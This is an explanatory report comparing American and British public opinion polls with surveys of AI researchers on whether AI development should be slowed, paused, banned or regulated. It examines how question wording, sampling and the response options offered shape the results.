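# Public and expert opinion on slowing AI development: how the surveys compare and what explains the gap

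## What the surveys ask, whom they ask, and four explanations of the gap

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States and Britain have repeatedly asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast and whether governments should slow, halt or regulate it. Academic groups and research institutes have put related questions to people who build or study AI. The two groups' answers differ a good deal. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, the survey centre that the Associated Press runs with the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In an October 2023 survey of AI researchers, about 35% preferred slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors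 on the Future of AI*).

The net slower score summarises each result as the percentage choosing "slower" or "too fast" minus the percentage choosing "faster" or "too slow". It is +56 for the American public and about −4 for the researchers.

That 60-point difference, though, comes from surveys that aren't directly comparable. AP-NORC asked Americans for a judgement about the present. Grace and colleagues asked researchers around the world which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The answers are also three years apart. How much of the gap would remain in a fair comparison, and why, depends on the wording of the questions and on who answered them.

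The pace of AI became a common polling topic after two open letters in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the statement, which proposed no policy on speed. Both letters drew many signatures and wide publicity, and the idea of a pause gave pollsters a specific proposal to ask about. By autumn 2026, the call had spread to AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes leaders of frontier AI companies asking for a slowdown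 so that regulation can catch up, and President Trump resisting it for fear of losing ground to China.

### Too fast, slower, paused, banned, regulated

In a pace question, respondents say whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at the right speed, or which speed would be best. Somebody who answers "too fast" has judged the pace but not endorsed any policy. Four policies might follow from that judgement, and headlines often conflate them.

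Slowing means developing AI at a lower speed without stopping. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed a slowdown in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) but can delay it to 2040. Pausing means stopping temporarily, usually with some condition for starting again. Prohibiting means banning some kinds of AI, most often superintelligence. Regulating means setting legal rules on how companies build AI or how anyone uses it. Such rules may not change the speed of development. For example, a rule about labelling AI-generated images would not.

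Consider an imaginary respondent, Dana, a nurse in Ohio. Dana thinks AI is moving too fast, because the hospital brought in two new systems in a year and trained nobody to use them. Dana doesn't want the United States to slow down on its own, and would agree to it only if China slowed too. (Many Americans care about this race to some degree: in a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), around four in ten called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% called it not too important or not at all important.) Dana opposes a pause on AI development, having read that AI helps chemists find drugs, but would ban superintelligence permanently and make hospitals test their tools before using them. These views are consistent, yet one poll would count Dana in the majority alarmed by AI's speed and another among the opponents of a pause.

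Real survey questions make this sorting even harder. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight told 1,509 American adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems able to outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. Dana might well say yes, since the proposed pause would not cover most drug-finding software. So the 67% probably includes some people who would oppose a general halt but mainly want rules or object only to very powerful systems.

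The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal body had written safety rules, and would also permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported 68% support. Respondents could give only one answer, even if they liked one half of the bill and disliked the other. The 68% is therefore a reasonable measure of support for the bill as the firm described it, but it doesn't measure how many people want the pause, how many want the ban, and how many want both.

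Experts also distinguish between these policies. In a survey of AI researchers described by The Decoder, a technology news site, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82% thought the public should control any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) that private companies develop. In July 2026, staff from several competing AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to support international work on tools that would let the world "pace" AI. They asked for the ability to slow down later, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

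Academic papers are also harder to compare because they can use terms differently. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans with separate measures of support for slowing AI and for banning some of it. The paper treats slowing as a soft form of regulation and a ban as a strong form, so the "broad public support for AI regulation" it reports includes support for policies that most newspapers would not call regulation.

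### Drawing a sample of the public

Pollsters reach the public mostly through panels, which are groups of people who have agreed to answer surveys from time to time. A probability panel recruits its members at random. According to *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew draws household addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter with a small payment enclosed and invites the adult with the next birthday to join. Each survey then goes to some or all of the panel's members.

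Not everyone joins or answers, so pollsters weight the results. Suppose graduates make up 30% of adults but 40% of respondents. Pollsters then multiply each graduate's answer by 0.75 and everyone else's by about 1.17, which restores the true proportions. Pew does this across many characteristics at once.

The margin of sampling error describes how far a survey result may differ from the truth by chance, because of who happened to be sampled. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ give some answer, the usual 95% margin is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is widest when $p$ is one half. For the 5,119 respondents in Pew's February 2026 survey, the formula gives 1.4 percentage points. Pew publishes 1.6 because uneven weighting reduces precision. The loss of precision was larger in AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 people, where the formula gives 2.1 points but the published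 margin is 2.9, about what a simple random sample of 1,100 people would give. Neither published margin covers errors from question wording or from differences between people who answer and those who don't.

That last worry is serious even for the best panels. Of the 5,854 panel members whom Pew invited in February, 87% responded, but most households had never joined the panel. When Gottfried and colleagues count those refusals and the members who later dropped out, the response rate falls to 3%.

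People volunteer for an opt-in panel, often for points or small payments, instead of being recruited at random. The pollster then selects and weights them to resemble the population. Nobody knows what chance a given adult had of being included, so any margin of error assumes that weighted volunteers think like everyone else. The choice of panel seems to have made little difference on the pace question. YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, found 65% of Americans saying "too quickly" and 1% "too slowly" around the start of June 2026; Pew Research Center's *Wave 187* (2026) had found 63% and 2% in February. Both polls could still share a flaw, for example if people with strong feelings about technology are more willing to answer surveys at all.

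### Drawing a sample of experts

No complete list of AI experts exists, so researchers build their own, usually from publications. Grace and colleagues found working email addresses for 18,459 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that the subject would not attract people with strong views about it. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had written papers in four AI-related categories of a large preprint archive, and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 5,318 who finished were about 5% of those invited.

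Pew used a third method to recruit experts for its 2024 comparison of experts and the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that staff listed authors and speakers from 21 conferences, emailed 7,933 people who seemed to live in the United States, and heard from 1,013 who qualified, about 13%.

The expert surveys had response rates of 15% and 13%, compared with 3% for Pew's public panel, but their samples are harder to correct for differences between those who replied and those who didn't. Pew can weight its public sample to match census figures for American adults. No such figures exist for AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted. Brian Kennedy, a senior researcher at Pew, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that these answers represent only the experts who responded. Pew's margin of error for the experts, ±3.1 points,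 is what the simple formula gives for 1,013 people, and it means little if, for example, enthusiasts were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in their own survey and found no signs of it large enough to change the results much.

The surveys also define "expert" differently. Pew's 21 conferences included NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning meeting, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York, so its "AI experts" may work on business applications or ethics. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a study comparing the public with AI practitioners, describes Pew's respondents as authors of AI publications, which omits the conference speakers Pew also surveyed. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, surveyed 350 experts on AI's future, who named regulatory capture, meaning companies gaining power over their own regulators, among their top concerns.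 Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research but are not known to be unusually good at forecasting, which is a separate skill.

Company leaders' views reach the public mostly through essays and interviews. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". His statement was important news about OpenAI, but it isn't evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

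### Four explanations

Suppose that some gap remains after all this. Four explanations are worth testing.

The lay error explanation, which many researchers would give, is that the public wants AI slowed because it is mistaken about facts that experts know. In a subset of 671 researchers from Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues object that scientists have often blamed public mistrust on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed.

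Second, the groups may value outcomes differently. A lorry driver and a machine-learning researcher could agree on how many jobs AI will replace and how much it will speed up medical progress, but disagree about whether the progress is worth the job losses.

Another possible explanation is that the public distrusts experts who have a stake in the answer. In February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions, which fits this explanation. But people who already dislike AI could also come to distrust the companies that make it, which would produce the same correlation.

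The last explanation, the opposite of lay error, is that the public may be better calibrated than the experts. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If the public's expectations about AI's harms and benefits match events better than the experts' do, its wish to slow AI development may be based on a sounder understanding than theirs.

| Explanation | What the data should show if it is right | What would count against it |
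|---|---|---|
| Lay error | Better-informed members of the public want less slowing; correcting a mistake reduces support for it | Informed people want as much slowing, or more |
| Different values | The groups still disagree about slowing when they expect the same outcomes | The gap closes once expectations match |
| Distrust of interested experts | People who distrust AI companies want more slowing, even at the same perceived risk; experts without a financial stake stand closer to the public | Trust and financial stake make no difference |
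| Better public calibration | The public's probabilities match later events better than the experts' do | Experts do as well or better on the same questions |

All of these tests have flaws. Better-informed people also tend to have more education and different jobs, so if they want less slowing, either their knowledge or their prospects may be the reason. Using AI is a poor measure of knowledge about it, and familiarity does not seem to bring approval. Pew found that adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, yet 48% of them expect it to harm society, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. On calibration, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), citing a forecasting panel, says that experts consistently predicted much faster AI progress than the public did, so people can evidently expect less from AI than experts do and still think it is moving too fast.

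Several of these explanations can also be true at once. The public can't be both mistaken and better calibrated than experts about the same fact, but it might overestimate job losses and be more accurate than experts about accidents. Dana could be wrong about what hospital software does, care more about patients' privacy than a programmer would, and also distrust the vendor.

A gap may also arise without any of the four explanations, from how the questions are asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which AI would probably reach a milestone and the other half for its probability by given years. The forecast date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 17 years away in one version and 34 in the other. If a change of format can double a forecast by specialists, different wording could plausibly account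 for some of the gap between a poll of the public and a survey of researchers. Asking both groups the same question, in the same or nearly the same words, would address this, because any difference that then disappeared would not have been a disagreement about AI.

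## Reading American polls on the pace of AI

Pollsters asked national samples of Americans about the pace of AI at least five times in 2026. Each time, about six or seven in ten people said AI was moving too fast, and few said it was moving too slowly. But the questions differed in small ways, and those differences matter when comparing the results with a survey of researchers.

In February, Pew asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 16% chose a fourth option, "not sure" (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a May poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI development and published three answers that add up to 100%, so nobody appears as undecided. Three weeks later YouGov asked a similar question, about whether AI was "advancing" too quickly, and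 12% gave none of the three answers. The later sample was 1,604 adult citizens, according to Weimer's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026). AP-NORC's September question was about AI technology in the United States.

| Poll (2026) | What respondents judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No view | Net slower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | AI "advancing" | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | +61 |
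| YouGov, 9–11 May | Pace of AI development | 71% | 27% | 2% | none | +69 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI "advancing" | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | +64 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI technology in the US "developing" | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% | +56 |

Most of the spring jump in the "too fast" share, and of its fall by June, probably comes from changes in how many people were undecided. If we leave the undecided out, the "too fast" share becomes 75% for Pew, 71% for YouGov in May and 74% for YouGov in June, so the fall between YouGov's two polls turns into a slight rise. This assumes that the undecided would have split like everybody else, which may be wrong, since many of them may not care. But some such adjustment is needed before comparing Americans with the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, because every researcher in those results chose slower, faster or the current speed.

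After the same adjustment, AP-NORC is the outlier. Its "too fast" share stays at about 65%, roughly ten points below Pew's, and its "too slow" share is at least four times as large as any other poll's. One possible reason is that its question mentions the United States. Someone worried about China could easily think that AI in general is moving too fast but American AI too slowly.

Fox News asked registered voters about the *use* of AI. Six in ten said it was moving too quickly, and one in three said the pace was about right (Bevan 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*). In principle, use is a separate issue from development. Dana, the imaginary nurse, has a complaint about use and might have no opinion about how fast OpenAI trains its next model. But both kinds of question get about the same answer, which suggests that many respondents are reporting a general feeling about AI and paying little attention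 to whether the question says "use" or "development".

### Party and age

In each poll with a party breakdown, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said AI was moving too fast, but the gap between the parties varied widely. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said so. Three weeks later, the figures were 71% and 66%, with independents lowest at 59%. In September, Labow reports, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. That gap of 22 points compares with 9 and 5 in the earlier polls, and nearly all of the difference comes from the lower Republican figure.

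Either politics or the way the polls were conducted could explain this. By late September company leaders had called for a slowdown, President Trump was against one, and Republicans without a strong view of their own may have adopted his. AP-NORC also used a different panel and a different question. A reference to the United States may carry more weight with Republicans, who, as Ortutay and Sanders note, care more than Democrats about competing with countries like China. If YouGov repeated its June question word for word, we would have a much better idea which explanation is right.

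Neither party has an obvious advantage on the issue. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Opinion could therefore polarise further if one party takes up slowing AI as a cause, though so far both parties' voters want the government to do similar things to keep AI under human control.

The polls contradict each other on age. In YouGov's May figures, 79% of people aged 65 and over said "too fast", compared with 64% of those under 30. But AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. A Fox News poll in December 2025, which asked about careful versus rapid development, also found younger voters more cautious. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) lists voters under 30 among the groups more in favor of caution and voters over 65 among those more in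 favor of rapid development.

Sampling might partly explain the polls' disagreement about age, because AP-NORC and Fox draw people at random while YouGov (2026) selects from an opt-in panel. But older people who volunteer for online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age. That should make YouGov's older respondents look less worried, yet they look more worried. Until someone explains the conflict, claims that the young (or the old) are the ones who want AI slowed deserve little weight.

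### Support for pauses and bans

Several pollsters have also asked what should be done about the pace. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

This seems at first to conflict with several polls in which about two-thirds of Americans favour a halt of some kind. Verasight found 67% support for a temporary pause, and *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill. The most detailed of these polls was done for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, interviewed 2,000 adults for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

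The survey dealt with two kinds of AI that do not exist in most people's daily lives, so respondents first read a description of each. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project or diagnosing patients. "Superhuman AI" meant systems well beyond the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Respondents then rated reasons for and against building each one, and chose how its development should proceed. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives these main results:

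- 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever.
- 57% thought the same of expert-level AI, made up of 17% for "never" and 40% for waiting until it is proven safe.
- 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.
- 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 12% opposed strong regulation.

The sponsor campaigns for restrictions, so the details deserve extra scrutiny. The descriptions were fairer than one might expect from such a sponsor. Respondents were told that the technology was controversial, and that its proponents expected great benefits and its critics great risks. They evidently took the benefits seriously, since 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. But the text on superhuman AI said that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within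 months or even weeks. That is about the most alarming version of the forecast, and it was presented without an opposing view.

The Institute's summary is less balanced than its questionnaire. It says that only 5% of Americans support the status quo of fast, unregulated development, but that figure counts only people who wanted AI built "as quickly as possible". Respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) groups both answers as "bought in", and puts that group at 17% of adults for expert-level AI in one place and just under one in ten in another. Either way, 5% is too low, though correcting it still leaves a majority against the status quo.

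A deeper problem with the 64% support for a pause is that respondents could support as many approaches as they liked. The three most popular, all ahead of the pause, were heavily regulated development, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software. Yet treating AI like software would presumably involve much lighter rules than treating it like a new drug. Since 73% supported slow, regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% must have supported both. Among respondents who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was the most popular approach, so some of them must have supported both. When people agree to each proposal in turn, their answers show that they are uneasy about AI, but not which policy they would choose.

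To find that out, a pollster has to make people choose. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules on AI, did this in June 2026 with 1,007 likely voters drawn from web panels. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results for three options, each matched against the other two. Under "no regulation", users would be responsible for anything illegal done with AI, and its makers would face no further rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. The "ban", which other pollsters call a pause, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build anything more powerful than today's systems, until research had shown that such systems would be safe.

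| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |
| Temporary ban or guardrails | 21% to 66% | 26% to 64% | 18% to 69% |

The same voters gave the same ban, described in nearly the same words, either 63% or 21% support, depending on what was presented alongside it. The published margin of error of 4.2 points is wide for a sample of this size, but far too small to explain a 42-point difference.

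These answers can be consistent. A voter who likes guardrails best, a temporary ban second and no regulation least will pick the ban in one question and reject it in the other. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 29% of the sample gave that pair of answers. For most Americans, then, a pause seems to be a fallback they would accept if the alternative were no regulation. Republicans and Democrats hardly differ in their first choice, but Republicans were 17 points less likely to prefer a pause to no regulation.

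Another item in the same poll shows how much a policy's label can affect support for it. In it, 82% of voters agreed that companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. The ban would similarly rule out more powerful systems until somebody shows they are safe, but 21% chose it over guardrails. At least 48% of voters must have agreed with the condition about control and also preferred guardrails to the ban. The ban would take effect at once, on anything more powerful than today's models, whereas the condition applies only to AI smarter than humans. Even so, I would guess that support differs mostly because a legal ban sounds drastic while a condition sounds like common sense.

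These comparisons are weaker evidence than a split-sample test, in which the pollster randomly assigns each half of the respondents a different version of the question and attributes any difference in the results to the wording. AIPI asked everyone every version, in a fixed order in the published questionnaire, after a series of questions about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Those earlier questions may well have raised support for restrictions of every kind, but it is harder to see how they could have made support for the ban fall so sharply once guardrails were an option.

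Support for AI rules also appears in polling by organizations that do not campaign for them. In a nationally representative survey in 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view.

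Outright opposition seems strongest when polls ask about superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 30% thought nobody should ever build superhuman AI, while 17% thought the same of expert-level AI. A year later, in late September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about "superintelligent AI", which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The difference between 64% in 2025 and 58% in 2026 is not evidence that opposition softened, because the firm changed both the question and the population. Voters in the 2026 poll may also have been objecting to companies building superintelligence as much as to superintelligence itself.

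### China and the cost to innovation

Opponents of a slowdown usually argue that it would give China the lead or deprive the United States of valuable inventions. A poll that leaves out these arguments may overstate support for slowing.

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks to the United States, and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. The wording somewhat favored that answer, since hardly anyone is against being careful, so the result is weaker evidence against the China argument than the margin suggests. A careful approach also need not be a slow one, even though the headline on Balara's report says voters want to "go slow". Voters who think careful development is the best way to beat China had no option that fully matched their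 view.

Many questions in AIPI's June poll included a sentence or two of argument from each side. When a proposal for formal safety reviews of advanced models came with critics' warnings about red tape and slower innovation, 65% of voters supported it and 19% opposed it. When voters chose between required and voluntary reviews with no arguments given, 65% chose required reviews and 22% chose voluntary ones. Briefly mentioning the drawbacks therefore seems to have had little effect.

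Support was lower for working with other countries on shared safety standards, with 55% in favour and 26% against overall, and 49% to 33% among Republicans. The opponents' case in the question was that American progress might slow while China carried on without restrictions, and that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies. One can't tell how much each warning contributed to the drop. But this was the weakest result of any safety proposal in the poll, and the question was the most explicit about rivalry with China.

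Concern about foreign rivals doesn't always make people want faster AI development. In another AIPI question, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% favored giving developers the freedom to innovate. A voter could choose the first answer because they want to win the race or because they want tight control over the technology. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 60% considered competition with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but 57% of the same sample wanted it halted until proven safe or never built.

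None of these questions offered a slowdown that the United States would carry out alone while China continued. Dana would reject that version, and it is close to what President Trump says he is resisting. The 80% for care in the Fox poll and the 55% for international standards both measure support for something easier to accept.

### How much voters care

*The Argument*, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. According to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, a quarter of voters expected extinction but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

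If 27% of voters expected AI to cause human extinction and 25% expected this without ranking AI in their top two issues, then about 2% expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. About 4% of all voters ranked AI in their top two without expecting extinction, or one in eighteen of the remaining 73%. Rounding makes both fractions rough, but voters who expect extinction seem hardly any more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue.

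It is hard to believe that so many people sincerely expect extinction yet rank other issues above it, though some may do so because they think no politician can prevent it. I suspect that many who answered "likely" were expressing unease more than making a forecast, and the answers to other questions fit this. In the same week, YouGov asked whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed. In August 2023, YouGov asked registered voters whether AI *could someday* pose a threat to the existence of the human race, and 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said yes, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a Florida radio station's account of the survey. The share of Americans who believe in extinction from AI is about a fifth, a quarter or three quarters, depending on whether the question is about what will happen, what is likely or what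 is possible. The surveys are up to three years apart, but opinion could not plausibly have changed enough to explain that range.

*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of May 2026 in which 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent. The combined 77% is far above the 6% in *The Argument*'s poll because respondents can call AI urgent without ranking it against other issues, whereas putting it in their top two issues means choosing it over prices, health care or immigration. The 6% is the better guide to how people will vote, but the 77% may be the better guide to how they would react if a regulation bill came up in Congress, since few of them would need persuading that something should be done.

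Jain and his colleagues think that most voters will see the danger as theoretical until it affects them personally, and that opinion could then change very fast. They compare it with abortion, where polls gave little indication of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans. This idea has some support in their finding that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. YouGov's June poll also found that 60% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their own community, while 48% thought new data centres were bad for the country. But people object to large buildings near their homes for many reasons, so those who oppose a local data centre don't necessarily oppose AI.

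The low priority voters give AI also limits what the pace questions can show. People who rarely think about a subject tend to answer from whatever is on their mind, including the previous question. This would help explain why support for particular policies varies so widely while the share saying AI is moving "too fast" stays within a few points from one pollster to the next. Voters' unease about the pace looks stable, but most do not seem to have decided what should be done about it.

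### Changes since 2023

Many reports in 2026 described Americans as turning against AI. Checking this requires putting the same question to the same population at different times, because a change in wording can easily be mistaken for a change in opinion, as YouGov's two spring polls show. The repeated polls that meet this standard mostly cover worry, harm and regulation, so they provide only indirect evidence of opinion on the pace of AI development.

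Americans became clearly more concerned about AI between April 2025 and March 2026. The share saying the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI rose from 69% to 74% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. For people's own day-to-day lives, that share rose 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Unfamiliarity is an unlikely cause, because the share who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% over the same period (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

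Going back to 2023, the polls are less consistent. In the Fox News series, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, 7 points more than two years before. If each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points (3 times the square root of two), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But in a series by Bentley University and the pollster Gallup, attitudes improved over the same two years before worsening. The news site Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults in 2026 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025.

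The two series can both be right. Fox measures how worried people are, while Bentley and Gallup measure whether they expect AI to do more harm than good. Someone who has found a chatbot useful at work may have become more positive about that balance and also more nervous about where AI is heading. A third comparison points to no increase in concern. In the August 2023 YouGov survey, 62% of registered voters were mostly or somewhat concerned about the growth of AI and about one in five were excited. In June 2026, AIPI offered likely voters a very similar set of answers, and 56% were concerned and 18% excited. The populations differ slightly and the wording may too, so I wouldn't call this a decline, but it does count against a steady rise since 2023. There is much better evidence that opinion soured between 2025 and 2026, though most voters were already worried before then.

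## Reading British polls on slowing and regulating AI

British pollsters ask about rules for AI far more often than about its speed. The only clear question about pace in recent years comes from a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults, conducted between 27 November and 19 December 2025. According to Diffusion's *UK Compass*, 65% thought AI was developing "too fast" and 2% thought it was moving too slowly, a net slower score of +63. The remaining third thought the pace was about right or had no view.

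Americans gave Pew Research Center almost the same answers two months later, for a score of +61. The wording is close enough for a fair comparison, and a two-point difference between polls of this size is not meaningful.

Diffusion advises campaigners, and its report recommends ways to win support for stronger rules. Its leanings probably made little difference here, because a question that offers both "too fast" and "too slow" doesn't obviously favour either, and Pew, which takes no position on AI policy, got the same result.

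The survey is less precise than its size suggests. YouGov interviewed extra Black and Asian adults and extra voters in marginal constituencies, and the weighting needed to correct for this widened the margin of error to 2.7 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 1,300 people.

No British pollster seems to have asked a clear question about pace since then, so we can't tell whether opinion moved after company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. The official surveys have much better samples, but they don't show this either. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 30,698 adults at randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026. The key findings in DSIT (2026) cover awareness of AI, use of it and worries about it, but not its pace or regulation. DSIT's dedicated tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), last appeared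 two years ago. In 2025 Ipsos surveyed 5,281 adults for the state research funder. Its report, *Public Attitudes to Science*, lists AI among the most divisive topics in science but also has no headline figure on pace.

### Speed as one side of a trade-off

Two other British polls mention speed, but only as something to weigh against safety or competition. Their results look very different.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours rapid innovation, published the first in July 2024. Given two approaches to AI, 43% of respondents in *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) preferred moving responsibly at the expense of speed, while 39% preferred moving fast to stay at the frontier.

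The second comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that argues for binding rules on AI. It polled 1,928 adults in September 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), by the institute's associate director, reports that 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products and services until "they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down".

Opinion may have hardened in the fourteen months or so between the polls, but surely not from 43% to 89%. Differences between the questions explain more of the gap. ITIF made people choose, and gave them a reason to want speed. The Ada Lovelace Institute gave them a single statement with no opposing argument, and people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. Another item in the institute's poll suggests that this happened. In that item, 38% agreed that keeping up with other countries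 on AI is important, even if it means lighter rules. At least 27% of the sample, or about seven in ten of those who said they would accept lighter rules, must therefore have agreed with both statements.

The 89% also concerns the sale of products, not the development of AI. A company could train larger models at full speed and still hold its products back until it had tested them. Dana, the imaginary nurse, would agree with the statement and might not care how fast anyone trains a model. Diffusion does not make this distinction when it cites the 89% as support for putting safety first even if this means slowing *development*. Of the three British results on speed, only Diffusion's own 65% comes from a question about pace.

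### Outlawing smarter-than-human AI

The main British evidence on bans comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful systems. YouGov polled 2,344 adults for the group on 16 and 17 January 2025. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 60% favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

This was the least popular of the four restrictions that Perrigo lists. A law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release had 87% support. Three quarters supported a legal ban on AI that can escape its environment, and 63% supported one on AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful. American voters showed a similar preference, since far more supported making companies demonstrate control over smarter-than-human AI than chose a temporary ban over guardrails. The British and American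 percentages can't be compared, because the nearest American question was whether people opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and someone can oppose that without wanting to make it illegal.

The 60% figure is nearly two years old and shows only how many people will accept a ban when the question offers nothing milder. In the American poll that varied the alternative, support for a temporary ban fell by two thirds when the other option was guardrails instead of no regulation. British pollsters don't seem to have run such a test, or to have asked a good question about a temporary pause recently.

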